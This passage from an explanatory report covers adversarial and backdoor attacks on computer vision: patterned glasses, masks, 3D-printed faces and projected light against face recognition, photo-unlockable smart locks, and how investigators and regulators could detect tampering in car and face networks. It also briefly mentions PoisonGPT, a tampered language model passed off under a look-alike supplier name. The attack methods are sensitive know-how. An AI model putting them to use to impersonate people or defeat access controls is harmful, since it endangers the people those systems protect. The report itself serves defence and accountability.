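Here $x$ stands for pictures of the attacker, $y$ is a picture of the victim and $f$ is the matching network. The mask $M$ confines the pattern $\delta$ to the frames. The first term is the similarity between the attacker's and victim's embeddings, averaged over many pictures of the attacker. TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and keeps the pattern smooth, because a camera would blur fine detail. In the toy example with three-number embeddings, the frames would have to raise the stranger's similarity from 0.36 to the threshold of 0.45.

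Impersonating someone is harder than avoiding recognition, because an impostor has to bring the embedding of their own face close to that person's, while someone avoiding recognition can move theirs almost anywhere.

Later researchers tried to make the accessories less conspicuous and more reliable. One group trained an image generator on pictures of real glasses so that its patterns would look like those on glasses a shop might sell. SASMask applies the idea to the decoration on a face mask and reports impersonation on commercial platforms as well as research networks.

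As with traffic signs, the main difficulty is that a pattern computed on a substitute network may not work on an unknown commercial one. Flat accessories also do little against an anti-spoofing check. Both problems led researchers to print whole faces in three dimensions. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes one such method, AT3D, which starts from a model that builds a face from an average shape and a set of adjustable features:

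$$\text{face} = \text{average face} + \sum_i \alpha_i \times \text{feature}_i$$

AT3D adjusts the numbers $\alpha_i$ instead of individual pixels. The result still resembles a face, which probably helps it transfer between matchers, since all matchers have to respond to facial features. It also has real depth. *Face De-Identification* reports that three-dimensional prints of this general kind got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems.

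This is stronger evidence about products than any of the experiments with glasses. But it counts systems rather than attempts, so it doesn't show how often a print would work at a particular door. It also doesn't show that the prints would defeat a phone with a good depth sensor.

Other attacks use light instead of a printed object. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) lists infrared lamps and patterned illumination alongside stickers and accessories. A recent method, ProjAttacker, projects the image of a computed mask onto the attacker's face.

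Android's spoof tests mainly use copies of the owner's face, and Android acknowledges that they do not cover lights or specially designed patterns. It says nobody had yet shown that such attacks work against depth-based systems, but that nothing in principle rules them out. A low spoof acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a system resists adversarial accessories.

For most phones, an attacker has little reason to use accessories, because a photo is enough to unlock the phone. Accessories make more sense where the liveness check is good, or where a guard would notice somebody holding up a picture.

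### Doors and border gates

In spring 2026, consumer associations in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei published tests of 30 popular smart locks. Three of them opened for photos, according to the OECD incident monitor entry *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026). *一张照片就能开门？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 天极网, adds that these were flat pictures taken with an infrared camera. An infrared sensor without depth measurement is therefore not enough protection. Only some of the 30 locks had face recognition, so the failure rate among those was above 10%.

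In *用打印照片秒開門… 中國消協實測智能鎖 這些功能有隱患*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, an engineer says printed photos can open smart locks because makers lower the recognition threshold so that the door opens almost instantly. But a stricter threshold alone wouldn't reliably keep out a good photo, which can match as well as the owner's own face. The explanation makes more sense if the makers also relaxed the liveness check.

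The same tests found a more common weakness in the cards supplied as spare keys. Of the 19 locks that came with such a card, 12 opened for a copy of it. A few locks also sent passwords or remote unlocking commands without encryption. A better face network may not make such a door safer, because a burglar will choose the easiest way in.

Depth sensing is becoming affordable for homes. T3's *SwitchBot launches world's first smart deadbolt lock with 3D facial recognition technology* describes a $169.99 lock that projects more than 20,000 infrared points. The accuracy figures come from the manufacturer. The lock also accepts cards, passwords and app commands, and each of these needs its own protection.

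Android can let a weak face-recognition system open a phone's lock screen without letting it authorise payments. Door locks lack this defence, one of the most useful a phone has, because an intruder who gets past the lock is already inside. A door lock can still limit the number of tries or require a code as well as a face, but either measure reduces the convenience people buy it for.

A shared door is also more likely to admit a stranger by chance. A phone usually compares a visitor with one owner, whereas an office door may search its whole list of employees. If the false match rate is 1 in 50,000 per comparison and the list has 1,000 names, a stranger's chance at each try is

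$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 2\%$$

The calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, which is only roughly true. The office could ask people to present a badge first, so that the system compares each face with a single record. The office could also set a much stricter threshold, but this would turn away more employees.

Automated border gates normally compare the traveller only with the picture in the passport's chip. A wrong match could let someone enter a country under another person's name. Officers usually watch the gates and would probably stop a traveller who held a photo in front of the camera. They would have less reason to stop someone wearing ordinary-looking glasses, so a subtle adversarial pattern or a backdoor trigger would be more useful to an impostor there than at an unattended front door.

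## Incident records and what regulators require

A search of published records found no confirmed backdoor in a deployed car or face-recognition system. The search covered selected US safety files on Tesla and the driverless-taxi company Waymo, an early catalogue of attacks on machine learning, studies of AI incidents, and TrojAI's final report. It did not cover court records or the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, so either could contain a case.

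Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was yet seeing hidden triggers in real-world use. They also mentioned that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack when tested on models from public repositories. However, the detectors had trouble with networks made differently from those in the trials, so they may have missed some backdoors.

The AI Incident Database probably would not show whether a backdoor caused an incident either. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), journalists, users and researchers submit its entries. They can only describe what they noticed, so someone whose car drove through a stop sign because of a backdoor would report only the missed sign.

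### Deceived face checks and malicious files

Criminals have deceived face verification without manipulating the network. The *Case Studies Page*, a forerunner of the ATLAS catalogue run by the US research organisation MITRE, lists a "camera hijack" attack. The attackers turned a victim's photo into a video and fed it to the face-checking software in place of the camera's image. According to ATLAS's later account, two people in China used this method to get into a local tax system and fraudulently collected $77 million through a shell company.

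The matching network worked correctly, as it does when shown a printed photo of a phone's owner, but the system needed a way to confirm that the pictures came from a real camera.

Some entries in incident catalogues record exercises rather than crimes. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an exercise in which MITRE's own team misled a commercial face-identification service with a physical attack. The exercise showed that the service was vulnerable, but it is not evidence that anyone has exploited the weakness in a real attack.

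People have also uploaded malicious models to public repositories, but the ones Reese and colleagues describe contained hidden code and no trigger. Some file formats can store code alongside the weights, and the computer runs it when it loads the file. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a demonstration in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid ransomware in a ResNet18 image-recognition model, and it ran automatically.

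A model file that contains malicious code can attack the computer that loads it, even if the network inside labels every picture correctly. A format that stores only numbers prevents this attack but does not stop a backdoor in the weights. Counts of "malicious models" in repositories are therefore poor evidence of how common backdoors are.

### One failure with two causes

In 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo attributed this to an August 2025 software update, not to misread signals. The software is designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how it predicts what other road users will do, and some cars that had stopped for a bus then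 drove on because the software wrongly determined that the cars were blocking the bus.

Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its engineers found the cause while analysing an increase in such events, and Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin passed another school bus while children were boarding. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had stopped and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on.

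The two failures would have looked much the same to a bystander. Only the company's internal records show that a software judgement caused one and a person's answer contributed to the other.

The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining the fix on 6 November 2026 because most reported incidents had occurred after its installation. The incident records have not settled what caused those later incidents, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to find out. Identifying the cause would be much harder for outsiders than for Waymo, which owns all the affected cars and can read their data.

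The first cause resembles a backdoor in that the feature for not blocking buses was already in the software but caused this behaviour only after an update to another part. Waymo noticed because the failure happened often. An attacker who used a trigger once would not cause a noticeable increase in failures.

Cars also fail at signs and signals for many other reasons. In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into closed motorway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some of the cars drove past ramp closure signs.

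NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that needs a supervising driver. The investigation began with complaints, including some that FSD failed to detect or display a traffic light correctly, and six reports of crashes after a car entered a junction on red. In a separate investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas, NHTSA is examining whether FSD fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded the camera's view. These cases give investigators good reason to consider ordinary errors first when a car misses a stop sign.

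### Why an attack might leave no record

An attack appears in incident records only if somebody reports its effects and somebody else finds the cause. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. These reports can arrive within days. After a Waymo taxi struck a child on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

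However, the order covers crashes, and a car can run a stop sign without crashing. NHTSA's investigation of the school-bus incidents began with media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The records also depend on how well companies report, and Electrek notes that NHTSA has a separate inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting.

The public may learn little about the role of driver assistance in a fatal crash. In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 in New Jersey ran a stop sign and hit a Honda, killing its 82-year-old driver. Local reports did not mention driver assistance. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a federal filing in which Tesla listed the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Tesla also reported having data from the car's event recorder and remote connection, but redacted three fields.

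The filing shows that driver assistance was on, but not whether the camera detected the sign or whether the car was using FSD or basic Autopilot, which isn't designed to stop for signs. There is no particular reason to suspect sabotage, but the public part of the filing would not have revealed it.

Investigation files can be equally uninformative to outsiders. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

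An attacker can remove the evidence by peeling a sticker off a sign in seconds or walking away with the glasses used to fool the face-recognition system. If the system stored only its output, such as "speed limit, 0.95" or "employee 214, accepted", nobody can later check what was in the picture. Storing every picture would help investigators but would take a lot of space, and at a door it would create a sensitive collection of faces.

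An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all attacks with a backdoor lead to a reported crash, half of those crashes leave usable pictures, investigators look for a trigger in one such case out of ten, and they manage to prove its existence half the time. The chance that an attack becomes a confirmed case is

$$q = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.0125$$

The chance that $n$ independent attacks produce no confirmed case is $(1-q)^n$. For 20 attacks, this is 78%. If someone initially considered "no attacks" and "20 attacks" equally likely, an empty record should raise their probability of "no attacks" only from 50% to 56%.

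The absence of confirmed cases would be much more reassuring if investigators looked for a trigger in every case with usable pictures. Then $q$ would be 0.125, and there would be only a 7% chance that twenty attacks left no confirmed case. The same absence of confirmed cases would raise the probability of "no attacks" to 94%.

### A missed stop sign and three explanations

Suppose a self-driving car drives through a stop sign and hits another car, and the police find a small yellow sticker on the sign. The sticker may have triggered a backdoor in the car's network, or somebody may have designed it to mislead a network that nobody had tampered with. The network may also have made a mistake unrelated to the sticker.

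A sticker on a missed stop sign is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose a fleet of cars misses 1,000 stop signs a year, two of them because of sticker attacks, and 5% of ordinary stop signs have stickers on them. About 50 of the 998 ordinary misses would then also involve a sticker, so the chance that a missed sign with a sticker had been attacked would be 2 in 52, or about 4%.

To do better, an investigator needs evidence from several sources:

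| Evidence | What it could show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The sign | Stickers, paint or ordinary damage | Police or road authority |
| Camera frames from the approach | Glare, dirt, or a mark that somebody later removed | Car maker |
| Label and score for each frame | Whether the network missed the sign or other software ignored it | Car maker |
| Planned path and driver's actions | Whether the car or the driver decided to continue | Car maker |
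| Map data | Whether the car had another source for the sign | Car maker or map supplier |
| Weights installed in the car | Whether they match the released version | Car maker or network supplier |
| Training pictures and labels | Pictures with the same mark and a false label | Car maker or data supplier |
| Access logs | Who changed the data or weights, and when | Car maker, supplier or cloud service |

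Regulators can demand some of these records. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter about FSD's behaviour at signals and signs, NHTSA asked Tesla for vehicle logs, event-recorder data, videos, and software and map versions. For each crash, it also asked for a timeline beginning 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline had to show how the system classified signals, certain signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct and matched the map, and the car's planned actions and the driver's actual ones.

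Such a timeline can separate an error in perception from an error in planning, as in Waymo's first explanation for the school buses. If the network did misread the sign, the investigator can run experiments on it:

1. Run the saved frames through the same network again, to confirm the error.
2. Remove the sticker from the frames digitally. If the network still misses the sign, the sticker probably didn't matter.
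3. Add the sticker to pictures of other stop signs, and compare the results with those for other stickers of the same size. If only this sticker changes the label, the network responds to it specifically.
4. Repeat the test on new networks of the same design, trained on data the investigator trusts. If they make the same mistake, the sticker probably exploits a weakness that ordinary training produces. If they don't, a backdoor becomes more likely.

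The fourth test is not conclusive, because a pattern designed for one network often fails on another, as the tests on production cars suggest. A sticker that fools only the installed network could be a backdoor trigger or an adversarial example made by someone who had the network's weights. Training pictures with the same sticker and a false label would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor, although careless labelling could also explain them.

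If the camera frames are gone, the investigator can't do the first two tests, and can do the others only if the police have kept the sticker. Videos taken from outside the car don't replace the frames. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis drive too fast near schools. The petition, described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), included three links to video footage. Footage of a speeding car can't show whether its network misread the sign, missed it, or read it correctly but other software failed to act on it.

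The car maker holds most of the evidence and has an interest in the outcome of the investigation. It may prefer to blame an incident on a stranger who used an adversarial sticker rather than on a dishonest supplier it should have checked. An independent investigator therefore needs the network's weights and the camera frames, not just the maker's summary of them.

### What car makers have to show

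In the EU, Japan and many other places, carmakers need official approval before they can sell a new type of car. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of this approval, and in the EU it has covered all new cars since July 2024. The carmaker must show that it has procedures for finding risks, including those from suppliers, and for detecting and responding to attacks on cars in use. It must also show that it applied these procedures to the new type of car, tested its protections, and can analyse attempted attacks afterwards.

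The maker would have to manage the risk of a backdoored sign reader from a supplier, but the regulation sets no limit on how often a sticker may fool the network and prescribes no test for hidden triggers. Most of the evidence is about the maker's process, and the maker has considerable freedom to decide which product tests are sufficient.

UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect software updates against tampering and to keep records of approved software versions, along with data for checking that nobody has changed them. New weights for a perception network that affect an approved function should fall under the same controls. These controls make it harder for an outsider to install a tampered network, but they don't help if the file the carmaker released already contained a backdoor.

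ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers the neural network in more detail. It calls for makers to argue that the AI is safe enough, using evidence about the training data, the design and the test results. But it deals with safety, meaning mainly unintended errors and faults, so a maker could have excellent evidence about fog and worn signs without having looked for a backdoor trigger. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers security, but it again deals mostly with process.

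The United States doesn't apply the UN regulations. Makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects and monitors recalls after the vehicles are on the road. Reports filed under the crash-reporting order can reveal a dangerous pattern, but the order doesn't require a maker to show in advance that its network has no backdoor.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses the attacks in question by name. Providers of high-risk AI systems must take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. Model poisoning here means tampering with a pre-trained component, such as a downloaded network. But the article doesn't apply directly to most of the systems discussed so far:

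| System | Does Article 15 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Perception network in an approved car | No |
| Camera system that identifies passers-by | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Phone that checks only for its owner | No |
| Door that searches a list of employees | Probably not |
| Border gate that checks a passport photo | Probably not |

The AI Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. When the EU writes new approval rules for AI safety components in vehicles, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Until then, a car can't be refused approval for failing to meet Article 15.

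The Act classes remote face identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, as high-risk. It exempts verification if the only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, and its introductory text gives unlocking a device and security access to premises as examples. An office door that searches a list of employees does identify people, but they present their faces deliberately, so it probably isn't high-risk either. For border control, the Act also exempts the verification of travel documents.

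The duties for remote identification were due in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law also moved the date for high-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules to 2 August 2028, but this doesn't bring cars under Article 15.

A different EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers phones and smart locks, and its main duties start on 11 December 2027. It will require makers to assess security risks and fix vulnerabilities, but it contains no specific test for backdoored networks. Specific limits on how often a device may accept a fake face still come mainly from the spoof-testing schemes of Android and the FIDO Alliance.

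Of all these rules, the AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence about the network itself. Providers must document how they tested accuracy and robustness. An outside assessor can get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other ways of verifying compliance have proved insufficient. Providers of remote identification systems can avoid an outside assessment if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. Because the network is opaque, an assessor who has the parameters still faces the detection problem that the TrojAI teams only partly solved.

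### What provenance records and signed weights add

To sign a network's weights, the maker first calculates a fingerprint, a short number derived from the whole file. Changing any one of the 140 million parameters in the larger *FaceNet* network would change the fingerprint. The maker signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the car or phone checks the signature before loading the network.

Signing a model helps when the attacker reaches the file after it has been signed. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in the AI platforms of SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to other customers' private models or data. A customer who had signed a model before uploading it could detect whether an intruder had altered it.

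The buyer also has to check who signed the file. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers offered a tampered language model under a name that closely resembled a trusted supplier's. An attacker could give such a file a valid signature, but not the supplier's.

A provenance record extends this protection to the steps before the weights were finished. It lists the training pictures, their labels, any downloaded network, the training code and the people who approved each step, with a fingerprint for each file. This is especially useful for datasets made up of links to pictures on other people's websites. Reese and colleagues explain that some of those web domains expire, and an attacker can buy one and replace its pictures. If the dataset's original makers stored a fingerprint of every picture, a check against those fingerprints would reveal the replacements, but not pictures that were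 already poisoned when they were collected.

Insiders are harder to stop. Reese and colleagues mention press reports that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sabotaged the training of AI models by changing code without permission. Requiring a second person to approve changes would make such sabotage harder, as would keeping the logs where the person training the network can't edit them. But a dishonest supplier could still write a false record.

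In the stop sign case, an investigator could compare the fingerprint of the car's weights with that of the released version. If they differ, somebody changed the file after release, or an update went wrong. If they match, the investigator can search the training history for the batch of pictures with yellow stickers. The record would also show which other cars use the same network, so the maker could replace it before anyone tried the same attack on them.
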